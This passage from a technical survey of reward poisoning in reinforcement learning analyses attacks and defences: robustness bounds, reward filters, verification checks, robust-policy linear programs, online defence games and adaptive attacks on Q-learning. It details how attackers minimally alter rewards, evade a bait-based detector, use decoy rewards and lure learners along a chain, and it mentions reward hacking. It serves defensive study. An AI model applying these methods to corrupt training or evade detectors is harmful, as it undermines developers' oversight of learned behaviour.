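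Later work has come closer to the lower limit. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves that the loss from corruption is proportional to $\zeta/n$, where $\zeta$ is the total corruption and $n$ is the amount of data. If the attacker makes changes of bounded size to a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower limit for linear Markov decision processes, a class of tasks with a simple mathematical structure. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) reports a similar match for agents that learn a model of their environment.

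The better rates depend on $\zeta$, which measures the size of the changes, so a single reward in the millions can make the 2023 bound useless. The theory also assumes that the defender knows $\zeta$. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives uncertain data less weight instead of discarding them, but its guarantee also becomes trivial if the corruption exceeds the level the defender assumed.

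What the defender can assume about extreme values often determines whether the remaining error is of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) filters gradients using only a limit on their variance, with a gradient error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers environments that react to the agent's policy, has an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ for gradients that can't exceed a fixed size.

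### Detectors and the attackers they faced

Many practical detectors have no such guarantee, so their value depends on which attackers their designers tried. *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes an early example. The agent trains in several environments, and the detector raises an alarm if rewards vary across them much more than normal. The defender must know the normal variance, and the method assumes that the attacker can't poison every reward in every environment. If three environments normally give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, an attacker who lowers the 3 to 2 reduces the variance and sets off no alarm. The introduction mentions experimental results, but the paper reports none.

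*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a filter for an agent that controls a wireless network. It clips each reward to between −2 and 2, then discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the running average of accepted rewards. The first average comes from ten clean rewards. In the test, the attacker reversed the reward's sign whenever the agent was doing well, and the filter clearly improved performance. This attacker adapted to the learner but not to the filter. The researchers also studied an attack that shrinks rewards, which did more harm than reversal at one setting, but they tested the filter only against reversal. Shrunken rewards would be harder to catch because they lie closer to the average. Each one accepted also moves the average closer to later false rewards.

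In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) designed an attack on a similar network. The attack alters rewards only when the agent's two value estimates differ widely. With their settings, it changed about one reward in eight but did more damage than changing every second reward on a fixed schedule. They did not test it against any defence.

*Bait* (2026) did test its detector against an attacker who knew about it. The detector looks for harmful reward functions in the training of AI agents by comparing the average reward for a set of bait responses with the average for other responses. A higher average for the bait counts as a warning. To evade detection, the informed attacker guesses that the responses with the highest rewards are bait and sets those rewards to 0. In doing so, the attacker may also stop rewarding the behaviour it wanted to teach.

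*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) instead trains the learner against a changing attacker, which leaves no separate detector to evade. In one training run, the attacker raised a goal's reward from 2 to 3, a value the learner had never seen, and the learner stayed somewhere with a low reward. After another round of training, it ignored the same attack.

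### When rare high rewards are genuine

A filter needs no confusion matrix and doesn't require the false rewards to follow a pattern. But it tolerates fewer errors than recovery with a known matrix, which worked in Pong when nine rewards in ten were wrong. The analysis of SEVER assumes that at most about one data point in sixteen is corrupt.

Both approaches can fail when a high reward is rare but real. Suppose one action gives a reward of 100 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, while another always gives 0.5. A filter that discards the 100s makes the first action look worthless, so the agent chooses the second and gets half the reward it could have. Majority voting and the distributional reward critic fail in the same way, while surrogate rewards keep the right average if the confusion matrix is correct.

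The true variance is 99, so a looser filter with a variance limit of 200 would keep the genuine rewards of 100. But it would also accept an action whose true reward is always zero if an attacker forges a reward of 100 once in a hundred tries. The genuine and forged records look identical, so no method that uses only the observed rewards can tell them apart, and someone has to check whether one of the 100s was real.

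### Checking some rewards against a trusted source

In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) worked out how many such checks a learner needs. They studied bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker sees each action and its reward before altering the reward, and the learner can pay to see the true reward, for example through an audit or a secure connection.

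Without checks, an efficient learner is easy to fool. The attacker picks a target action and reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner chooses any other action. The learner soon tries the other actions only rarely, so over $T$ rounds the attacker has to falsify only about $\log T$ rewards, times a constant that depends on the problem. A filter has nothing to discard, because the other actions always show 0. Rangi and colleagues also proved that an attacker with a budget smaller than order $\log T$ can't defeat UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, because UCB keeps returning to every action.

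Their simplest defence has two phases. The learner first checks every reward until it is confident which action is best, with at most a $1/T$ chance of error. It then repeats that action for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards. The expected number of checks is of order

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $i^*$ is the best action and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between its average reward and that of action $i$. With a difference of 0.1 and a million rounds, this comes to about 1,400 checks for each inferior action, before a constant factor. A billion rounds would need only about 2,100. The learner's regret is then of the same order as it would be with no attacker. Rangi and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least order $\log T$ checks to achieve this.

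Checks avoid the limit on filtering because that limit depends on the attacker making two different environments produce the same data. Checked rewards are uncorrupted, so the attacker cannot make an action that succeeds 45 per cent of the time look like one that succeeds 55 per cent. In the second phase, false rewards have no effect because the learner doesn't use them. The defence therefore works even if the attacker alters every unchecked reward, whereas without checks regret must grow in proportion to the total corruption.

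The formula can still require more checks than there are rewards. If two actions differ by only 0.001, it gives almost 14 million checks for a million rounds. With a fixed budget of $B$ checks, $K$ actions and an attacker who can make unlimited changes, worst-case regret is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$.

If the attacker's changes total at most $C$, a combined method called Secure-BARBAR keeps regret to roughly the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt{B}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on $K$. This holds only if the attacker chooses each change before seeing the action. For an attacker who sees the action first, Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result that requires the defender to know $C$.

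They left the extension to full reinforcement learning for future work. A follow-up, *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), examines attacks in tasks with several states but offers no system of checks. If false rewards can take any value, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment can force any efficient learner to follow a target policy. The total change required over $T$ episodes is only about $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

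Keeping rewards within a known range can block some of these attacks. In one example, an agent has two steps and starts in a state where staying earns 0.25. Moving leads to a second state where staying earns 0.6. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, and alters rewards only when the agent disobeys. Even if the attacker reports 0 for moving, the agent earns 0.6 by moving and then staying, against 0.5 for staying twice. The attacker would have to report a negative reward for moving, which a range of 0 to 1 rules out. It could instead raise the rewards for obeying, but then it would have to keep altering rewards throughout training.

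Extending the checks directly to tasks like this would mean verifying enough rewards for every action in every state. The cleaning robot with two rooms has only four combinations of state and action. In Atari games, almost no screen appears twice, so the learner would also need a way to apply each check to similar situations.

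## Choosing a policy that is safe for every plausible true reward

A defender who can't check any rewards may still know that the attacker changes them as little as possible. In the robust-policy method of Banihashem and colleagues, the defender finds every set of true rewards that such an attacker could have turned into the observed ones, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across those sets.

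### What a small change gives away

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with true rewards of 10, 3 and 9. An attacker wants it to choose action 2, and wants that action to lead each of the others by a margin of 1. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by Euclidean distance, turns the rewards into 7, 8 and 7. The undefended agent then picks action 2 every time and earns 3 instead of 10. (The original example has seven actions, but the attacker leaves the other four alone.)

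The defender sees only 7, 8 and 7. If anyone attacked, action 2 must be the target, because it now looks best. The attacker would not have raised action 1 or action 3, since that would cost more and make the goal harder to reach. The distance is smallest when action 2 rises by exactly as much as the others fall in total, and here it rose by 5 while they fell by 3 and 2. The true rewards must therefore be

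$$(7+a,\;\; 8-a-b,\;\; 7+b) \qquad\text{with } a, b \ge 0$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, nobody attacked. In fact $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, but the defender can't know that.

Now let the agent take the three actions with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Its expected true reward is

$$7 + p_2 + a\,(p_1 - p_2) + b\,(p_3 - p_2)$$

If the agent takes action 2 more often than action 1, a large enough $a$ makes its expected reward arbitrarily low, and $b$ does the same for action 3. A policy that guarantees a minimum expected reward must therefore take action 2 no more often than either of the others. The worst case is then $a = b = 0$, which gives $7 + p_2$, so the best choice is to take each action a third of the time. The agent then earns 22/3, or about 7.33. It earns the same under the true rewards, because both sets of rewards add up to 22.

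This policy still takes action 2, the false action, a third of the time. Splitting equally between actions 1 and 3 would earn 9.5 under the true rewards, but its guarantee is only 7. Following the worst-case rule therefore loses 2.17 under the true rewards in order to raise the guarantee by 0.33. If the defender thought the true rewards were either 7, 8 and 7 (no attack) or 10, 3 and 9 (an attack), avoiding action 2 would earn more on average whenever the chance of an attack exceeded about 13 per cent.

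### From one choice to a whole task

In most tasks an action also affects where the agent goes next, so the defender has to compare whole policies. The occupancy $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The policy's score is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its occupancy. This equals the policy's discounted return times $1-\gamma$.

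The defender finds the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ by solving the task with the poisoned rewards $\widehat R$. It then looks at the neighbours of that policy, which differ from it in a single state. Some neighbours trail the target by exactly the attacker's margin, and only these can have forced the attacker to change anything. Banihashem and colleagues proved that a true reward function $R$ is plausible exactly when

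$$R = \widehat R + \sum_i \alpha_i\left(\psi^{i} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger}\right) \qquad\text{with every } \alpha_i \ge 0$$

where $i$ runs over those neighbours. Undoing the attack takes reward away from what the target policy does and gives it to what the neighbours do, in unknown amounts $\alpha_i$. As with the three actions, a policy that loses from any of these shifts could lose without limit. The defender therefore solves

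$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_{s,a} \psi(s,a)\,\widehat R(s,a) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,a}\left(\psi^{i}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}\right)\!(s,a)\;\psi(s,a) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The occupancy $\psi$ must also be one that some policy can produce, so the time the agent spends in each state has to match how often it starts there and how often it arrives there. Every condition is linear in $\psi$, so a standard linear programming solver can find the best solution. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\psi(s,a)$ divided by the total of $\psi$ over all actions in that state.

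This policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least its score under the poisoned rewards. The defender can calculate this minimum without seeing any true rewards, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed minimum.

In the two-room cleaning robot example, the thrifty attack described earlier made staying in the hall and going to the kitchen both look worth about 14.4, with staying slightly ahead. If the robot starts in the hall, staying puts all its occupancy there, while leaving at once puts 0.1 on the move and 0.9 on the kitchen. The constraint requires leaving to get at least 55 per cent of the weight. The robot can meet this requirement by leaving the hall with a probability of about 11 per cent at each step, which gives a true return of 14.4.

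Leaving at once would earn 18, and its guarantee is lower than the mixture's by only a fraction of the attacker's tiny margin. The linear program still selects the mixture because it maximises only the guarantee, regardless of how much more another policy would earn.

A test on a chain of four states gave a similar partial recovery. On the true reward, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defence 0.03. The defended agent followed the target in three states and mostly departed from it in the fourth. With 100 states, the defence took 1.8 seconds on a laptop and the attack 0.13 seconds. In the worst case, the computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states could multiply the time by 16.

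### A floor, not a promise to beat the undefended agent

The floor does not guarantee that the defended agent does as well as an undefended one. In the 2021 version of their paper, Banihashem and colleagues proved that it can do arbitrarily worse for some tasks and true rewards. This can happen when several manipulations are plausible, because protecting against one may move the agent away from places where the true rewards are high if the attacker used another.

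The picture is better when actions don't affect which state comes next. Let $\Delta_\dagger$ be the undefended agent's loss compared with the best policy, $\epsilon$ the attacker's margin and $|S|$ the number of states. The defended agent then loses at most

$$\max\left\{|S|\,\epsilon,\;\; \tfrac12\Delta_\dagger + \tfrac{2|S|-1}{2}\,\epsilon\right\}$$

so for a large attack the defence removes about half the loss. In the example with three actions, the undefended agent loses 7 and the bound is 4. The actual loss is 2.67.

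They also proved that no other defence can guarantee a loss much below half that of the undefended agent. Suppose the target shows a reward of 8 and 100 other actions all show 7. The attacker may have lowered only one of them, from $7+\alpha$, and raised the target from $8-\alpha$. The undefended agent then takes the target and loses $2\alpha - 1$. A defender can't tell which of the 100 actions is the good one, and there must be at least one that it takes no more than 1 per cent of the time. If that action is the good one, even a defender that always avoids the target loses $0.99\alpha$, which is nearly half the undefended agent's loss when $\alpha$ is large.

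### Other ways to count the cost of an attack

Everything so far assumes that the attacker minimises Euclidean distance and that the defender knows it. The results change a lot with other measures of cost:

| What the attacker minimises | Can the defender guarantee a minimum true score? | How hard is it to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Yes | Easy |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Yes | Easy |
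| Largest single change | Not for some poisoned rewards | NP-hard |
| A distance from a known family that excludes the largest single change, but the defender doesn't know which | Yes | NP-hard |
| Possibly nothing | No | No policy has a guarantee |

No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem efficiently. The last row resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. If every change is equally hard for the attacker to make, the poisoned rewards contain no information about the true ones.

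An attacker who minimises the sum of the changes would turn 10, 3 and 9 into something like 10, 11 and 9, with nearly all of the change going to the reward of the target, action 2. The best defence is then to avoid action 2 completely, which earns the agent at least 9. The best policy for the same poisoned rewards can therefore depend on what the defender believes the attacker is minimising.

An attacker who keeps the largest single change as small as possible removes the evidence about the true rewards. Suppose four actions show rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attacker wanted a margin of 1. The true rewards could be $1-x$, $x$, $-x$ and $-x$ for any large $x$. The attacker had to change the first two by $x$, and could then raise the last two by $x$ without making the largest change any bigger. Any policy takes at least one of the last three actions less than half the time. If that action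 is the one with true reward $x$, the agent's expected reward falls without limit as $x$ grows.

A defender who knows only that the attacker uses some distance from the family in the fourth row can still easily guarantee a minimum score. No such attacker raises the reward of an action that the target policy avoids, so a policy that never takes the target policy's action in any state earns at least its poisoned score. That minimum can be very low. The target policy has the robot sweep whichever room it is in, and a robot that never sweeps would walk back and forth between the rooms and earn nothing.

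### How large a margin to allow for

A defender can calculate the attacker's margin from the poisoned rewards. If the attacker changed anything, the margin equals the gap between the target and its closest neighbour under those rewards, which in the first example is 8 − 7 = 1. Uncorrupted rewards have gaps too, so Banihashem and colleagues use a defence parameter, $\epsilon_D$, the largest gap that the defender will treat as a possible attack. If the gap is larger than $\epsilon_D$, the defender trusts the rewards and follows the policy that scores best under them.

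The table shows what happens to the three actions when the defender sets this limit at 2. The size of an attack is the Euclidean distance between the corrupted rewards and the true rewards.

| Attacker's margin | Observed rewards | Cost of attack | True reward without defence | True reward with defence | Floor the defender calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10, 3, 9 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
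| 1 | 7, 8, 7 | 6.16 | 3 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 2.01 | 6.66, 8.67, 6.66 | 6.98 | 3 | 3 | 8.67 |
| 3 | 6.33, 9.33, 6.33 | 7.79 | 3 | 3 | 9.33 |

With no attack, the gap between 10 and 9 looks suspicious, so the agent mixes actions 1 and 3 and loses 0.5 in reward by being cautious. An attacker who knows the limit can defeat the defence by choosing a margin just above it, which requires changing the rewards by only 13 per cent more than the smallest attack does. Even a margin of 3 requires only 26 per cent more. The calculated floor is also most misleading when the defence has failed, because a larger margin makes the target look better.

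Raising the limit doesn't weaken the defence against an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible, since the defender reads the actual margin from the rewards. But it can make the agent do worse when nobody has corrupted the rewards. If the true rewards were 10, 3 and 4, and the defender treated every gap as suspicious, the agent would split its choices evenly between the actions worth 10 and 4, needlessly losing an average of 3 per step.

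A defender might do better by also considering how likely the observed pattern would be without an attack. When true rewards can take many values, two runners-up are unlikely to have exactly the same reward, but an attack that changes the rewards as little as possible routinely produces such ties. The worst-case rule ignores this, and Banihashem and colleagues suggest adding prior knowledge about the true rewards as future work.

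No limit protects against an attacker who also raises the reward of a bad action to use it as a decoy. For example, if a fourth action has a true reward of 0, the attacker can report rewards of 6.8, 8, 6.8 and 7. Action 4 is then the only runner-up, so the defender mixes it equally with action 2. The agent earns 1.5, half what it would earn with no defence, although the defender calculates that it will earn at least 7.5. This attack requires a larger change to the rewards, 9.44 instead of 6.16. The guarantee doesn't cover it because an attacker making the smallest change needed would have left action 4's reward alone.

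### Tests in two small environments

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence in two simulated tasks, a navigation task with nine states and two actions and a grid world with 18 states and four actions. In the grid world, the agent walks to a goal, and the attacker's target policy takes it through cells with a reward of −10. In both tasks, one action in ten fails and sends the agent to a random state, so that every policy visits every state, as the theory requires.

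In Navigation, the best policy scores 0.45 and the target policy −0.26. In the grid world, they score −0.70 and −1.75. The researchers tried margins and limits from 0.1 to 0.9. The defence clearly beat the target policy in both tasks whenever the limit was at least as large as the margin, and had no effect otherwise, as the theory predicts.

They then added random noise to the rewards, either before the attacker saw them or after the attack. The defended agent still did better than the undefended one on average over 100 runs, but noise after the attack did more harm because it breaks the ties between poisoned rewards. If the poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7 arrive as 7.02, 8 and 6.97, the defended agent treats only action 1 as a runner-up, so it mixes actions 1 and 2 and earns 6.5 instead of 7.33.

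The software normally treats two gaps as equal if they differ by at most 0.0001. Raising this tolerance to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards, but could lower the score when there was no noise, because the defender then counted policies that the attacker hadn't pushed down. An agent that estimates its rewards from experience will always have some of this noise. It will also have to estimate how its actions change the state, which the defender in these tests knew exactly.

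### Plausible rewards without a thrifty attacker

Other methods define the plausible rewards without assuming anything about an attacker's costs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses agents that exploit flaws in a reward their designers wrote, like the boat that circled a lagoon. The designers assume that the true reward has a certain correlation with the written one. Training then alternates between finding the reward function within this assumption that gives the policy its lowest score and improving the policy under that function. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the worst case easier to describe. Both versions earned higher worst-case rewards than ORPO, an earlier method, in every task tested.

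That assumption suits accidental errors better than deliberate poisoning. If the three actions are equally common, the correlation between the true rewards of 10, 3 and 9 and the poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7 is −0.99. A defender who assumed even a weak positive correlation would rule out the true rewards.

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. It certifies both the action the agent takes in a given state and its expected total reward. These certificates hold whatever the attacker's motives, but only if the attacker changed a limited amount of the data. The thrifty attack changes the reward for an action wherever it appears in the data, so it could easily change more than a certificate allows.

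### Learning the limit over repeated rounds

An attacker can respond to a fixed limit, so a defender might try to learn a good limit from experience. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) studied this as a game played over $T$ rounds in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*. Their attacker adapts to the defence between rounds; attackers who respond to the agent's learning within a training run are a separate problem.

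Each round has a new true reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1, while the effects of actions stay the same. The attacker and the defender choose their parameters at the same time, each from a finite list. In the main application, the attacker's parameter is the margin and the defender's is a guess at that margin. The attacker sees the true rewards and poisons them. The defender, who sees only the poisoned rewards, computes a robust policy and then learns that policy's true score. The attacker learns the defender's parameter, its policy and the probabilities it used to choose the parameter, and both sides then adjust.

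Regret here means the total true score that the defender loses compared with the best single parameter in hindsight, holding the attacker's choices fixed:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho(\theta, t)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho(\theta_t, t)$$

where $\rho(\theta,t)$ is the true score in round $t$ with parameter $\theta$. Low regret does not have to mean a high score. If every parameter on the defender's list is below the attacker's margin, they all produce the target policy. The defender then has no regret at all, and in the three-action example the agent would still earn 3 instead of 10.

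#### One true score per round

The simpler of the two algorithms, Exp3-DARP, uses Exp3, a standard method for choosing among options when an opponent may set the payoffs. It gives every parameter a weight and picks parameters mostly in proportion to their weights, with a small chance of picking any of them. After each round it raises the weight of the parameter it used, based on the true score divided by the probability of having picked that parameter. If the defender picks a parameter 10 per cent of the time and it scores 0.8, the algorithm credits it with 8 each time it is picked. This averages 0.8 over all rounds, so parameters that the defender rarely picks still get fair credit. The correction adds variance, as surrogate rewards do.

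With $D$ parameters, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T D \ln D}$$

For 20 parameters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 770, or 0.08 per round, before a constant factor. Over a million rounds, it falls to about 0.008 per round. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the true rewards, and no algorithm can improve on its dependence on $T$ in that case. This remains true even if the defender sees the full true reward function and the attacker's probabilities after each round. In the proof, every true reward function leads to the same poisoned rewards, so nothing the defender sees beforehand helps it predict the next score.

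#### The full true reward function

If the true rewards in each round are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the defender can do better with OMDUCB-DARP. To use it, the defender must see the whole true reward function and the probabilities with which the attacker chose its parameter after each round. The defender can then replay every combination of attack and defence parameters on the true rewards and keep a table of the average results. It predicts that the attacker will use the same probabilities in the next round, and shifts its own probabilities towards the parameters that do best against them.

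The regret depends on how much the attacker's probabilities change from round to round. It is of order $\log T$ if the attacker never changes its parameter, about $T^{1/4}$ if the attacker uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, and about $T^{1/3}$ for a broad class of other learning algorithms. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these are about 9, 10 and 22, compared with 100 for a square-root bound. The faster rates apply to attackers who adjust slowly, because the proof sets the attacker's learning rate as well as the defender's.

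The algorithm is named after upper confidence bounds, which allow for uncertainty in the table. In this version the allowance is the same for every entry in a given round, so it can't affect which parameter the defender prefers.

### What a defender loses by knowing less

An agent that treats the poisoned rewards as true adopts the target policy in every round it is attacked, and its regret can grow linearly with $T$. Nika and colleagues proved that two better-informed defenders can also have linear regret.

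One approach ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from the true rewards of earlier rounds. Suppose that in each round one of two actions, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and nobody attacks. An agent that uses the current rewards gets 1 every round. An agent that uses only past rewards can do no better than guess, so it gets 0.5 per round on average and its regret over $T$ rounds is $T/2$. This argument requires the true rewards to change unpredictably. If they stayed the same, past true rewards would soon be enough to identify the better action.

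The other defender sees the poisoned rewards and the history but doesn't know the attack model, the rule that turns true rewards into poisoned ones. In the proof, the true rewards of three actions are either 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, with equal probability. The attacker uses a different model in each case, so that the poisoned rewards are always 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. A defender who knows which model was used can recover the true rewards and earn 0.7 per round. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to always take action 1, which earns 0.6 on average, so the defender loses at least 0.1 per round. The proof instead has this defender choose randomly between actions 1 and 3, which earns 0.55 and loses 0.15. It mistakenly gives the regret as $0.55T$, but regret is still linear.

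These results show that knowing the attack model is valuable, but they don't show how to identify it. Both of the paper's algorithms take the model as given and learn only its parameter. The learner in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* needs no such model. In bandit tests, adaptive attackers raised its regret more than non-adaptive ones, though regret stayed low in both cases.

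### Results over 10,000 rounds

Nika and colleagues tested their algorithms on Navigation, the grid world and the seven-action example, using the thrifty attack. Both sides chose from 20 parameters between 0 and 0.95. The attacker wanted the agent to follow the target policy and cared very little about how much it changed the rewards.

When the rewards came from a set designed to make different policies best, Exp3-DARP's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in all three tasks. Regret grew linearly for an undefended agent and for a defender who always used the parameter 0.5. In Navigation, the researchers also tested a version of Exp3 that ignores the poisoned rewards and treats every policy as a separate option. It had to choose among 512 policies instead of 20 parameters, and its regret began to level off only very late. They didn't try this version in the grid world, which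 has almost 69 billion policies, or in the seven-action test, where having only seven options would have given it an advantage over their own method.

OMDUCB-DARP settled on a good strategy in under 100 rounds with random rewards and in about 30 rounds in the grid world. It had much more information than Exp3-DARP, so the two algorithms' results aren't directly comparable.

A defender who always uses 0.5 is a weak opponent for these algorithms because the attacker can choose a larger margin. In the version of the defence that treats the parameter as an upper limit, a fixed value of 0.95 would have covered every margin on the attacker's list. Nika and colleagues instead have the defender guess the exact margin, and they report that guessing too high also lowers the score in Navigation. They didn't test an attacker whose list includes larger margins than the defender's.

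### Where would the true scores come from?

Exp3-DARP needs a true score after every round, through a channel that the attacker can't touch. That could be realistic for a company that retrains a system every week on cheap automatic ratings and then audits how well it worked. The audit can be noisy, as long as its errors average to zero, but 10,000 rounds would require 10,000 audits. In the bandits studied by Rangi and colleagues, on the order of $\log T$ checks are enough, both for their two-phase defence and for a variant based on UCB. This is because each action's average reward stays the same, whereas in the game studied by Nika and colleagues the true rewards can change completely between rounds, so old checks may be useless.

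*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) uses similar feedback to defend a trained agent against attacks on its observations. The defence prepares a set of robust policies in advance and shifts weight between them according to the rewards they earn in use. This works as long as the attacker doesn't tamper with those rewards, which a defender against reward poisoning can't assume.

OMDUCB-DARP needs far more information. In the grid world, the defender would have to learn 72 true rewards after every round, one for each action in each state. The defender would also need the attacker's probabilities, which a real attacker would not reveal, but could estimate them from past margins if they changed slowly. A defender who knew this much about the true rewards might do nearly as well by training on their average and ignoring the poisoned ones, unless the true rewards varied a lot from round to round.

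Even one trusted reading can help the defender more than a well-chosen parameter. Suppose the defender in the three-action example checks action 2 and finds a true reward of 3 instead of 8. An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves their total at 22, so the true rewards of actions 1 and 3 must add up to 19. Choosing each of them half the time then guarantees an average reward of 9.5, compared with 7.33 without the check.

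## Attackers who adapt to the learner

A non-adaptive attacker sets its false rewards before each training run and doesn't change them during the run. An attacker who can watch the agent learn can wait until a false reward will change what the agent does next. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues worked out how much this ability helps the attacker. Their attacker sees the Q-table of an ordinary Q-learning agent before it alters each reward, and it may raise or lower the reward by at most $\Delta$.

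### Changes too small to matter

If $\Delta$, the most the attacker can change any reward, is small enough, watching the agent doesn't help the attacker. In the long run, no entry in the agent's table can be further than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ from its value in $Q^*$, the optimal table for the true rewards. The proof compares the agent's table with two imaginary ones that follow the same states and actions, one with every true reward raised by $\Delta$ and one with every true reward lowered by $\Delta$. Whatever the attacker does, each of the agent's entries stays between the corresponding imaginary ones. The imaginary tables converge as usual to values $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ above and below those in $Q^*$, because changing every reward by $\Delta$ changes every return by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. The bound requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rates to shrink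 as in the convergence theorem for surrogate rewards.

Let $g$ be the largest amount by which the target policy's action falls short of the best action in any state. The attacker can narrow that gap by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the attack fails if $\Delta < (1-\gamma)g/2$.

A fixed attack is guaranteed to succeed if $\Delta > (1+\gamma)g/2$. The attacker raises the target actions' entries in $Q^*$ by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, lowers the other entries in those states by the same amount, and computes the rewards that would produce the new table. Each reward changes by at most the shift in one entry plus $\gamma$ times the shift in the next state's value, so the change never exceeds $\Delta$.

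For the cleaning robot in the hall, leaving at once is worth 18, and sweeping once before leaving is worth 17.2, so $g = 0.8$. An attacker who wants the robot to sweep whichever room it is in will therefore fail if $\Delta$ is below 0.04 and can succeed if it is above 0.76. The ratio of the second threshold to the first is always $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 here and 199 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

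The theory doesn't determine what happens in between. For the robot, changes of slightly more than 0.4 are enough to make staying in the hall look better than leaving. At exactly 0.4, the robot sees rewards of 1.4 for sweeping the hall, 1.6 for sweeping the kitchen and −0.4 for leaving the hall, so staying and leaving are both worth 14.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers give good actions a large lead over bad ones. Multiplying all rewards by ten would widen every gap, but it would not help if the attacker's changes also grew tenfold, as they might if the attacker is a user who chooses the rating.

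### Luring the agent along a chain

An attack can work much faster if the attacker watches the agent. The main example in the 2020 paper is a row of four ordinary states with a goal at the right end. The agent starts next to the goal. Each move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to follow this policy except in the leftmost state, where it should move left into the wall.

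A fixed attack has trouble because the agent hardly ever visits the leftmost state, and it can't learn from rewards what to do there until it does. Once it has learned to move right, it moves left only when it acts at random. In the experiments it took a random action a tenth of the time, so it moved left on 5 per cent of steps. At that rate, it takes about 8,000 steps on average to reach the leftmost state for the first time, and each extra state in the row makes the wait about 19 times longer. With eleven ordinary states, it would take about 7 trillion steps.

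The adaptive attack first rewards left moves everywhere, so that the agent walks to the wall at the leftmost state and learns to move left there. It then works back towards the goal, teaching the agent to move right in each of the other states. The order matters because an agent that had first learned to move right in the second state from the left would reach the leftmost state only through random exploration.

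At each step, the attacker uses the Q-table to calculate the smallest change that will have the desired effect at once. When the agent takes an action that the attacker wants, the change is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\text{best other entry} - \text{this entry after an honest update} + \text{a small margin}\right]$$

or zero if the action would already lead. Suppose the other action's entry is 0.5 and an honest update would leave this one at 0.3. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.9, as in the experiments, adding slightly more than 0.22 to the reward is enough. With a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker would have to add more than 20. The attack is therefore much easier against an agent that nearly overwrites its old estimates at each step than against one that learns slowly.

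In the five-state chain, a fixed attack that could change each reward by at most $\Delta = 0.2$ left the agent without the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. For an adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$, the average was 30.4 steps. The adaptive attack's limit was five times higher, but fixed attacks gained little from higher limits. With $\Delta = 0.1$, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones, so the advantage of adapting to the learner depends on being able to make large changes. Both kinds of attack still succeeded with $\Delta = 0.1$, even though this is below the threshold of 0.132 that guarantees success in this chain.

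Zhang and colleagues proved that the expected number of steps without the target policy under the adaptive attack is at most

$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-p} + \frac{|A|}{1-p}\left(\frac{|A|}{p}\right)^{k} D$$

if $\Delta$ is large enough never to restrict the attacker. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest possible episode, $p$ is the share of random actions, and $k$ is the number of states where the attacker cares what the agent does. $D$ is the expected time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. In a grid, $D$ grows no faster than the square of the number of states. But with two actions and $p = 0.1$, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if $k$ grows no faster than its logarithm.

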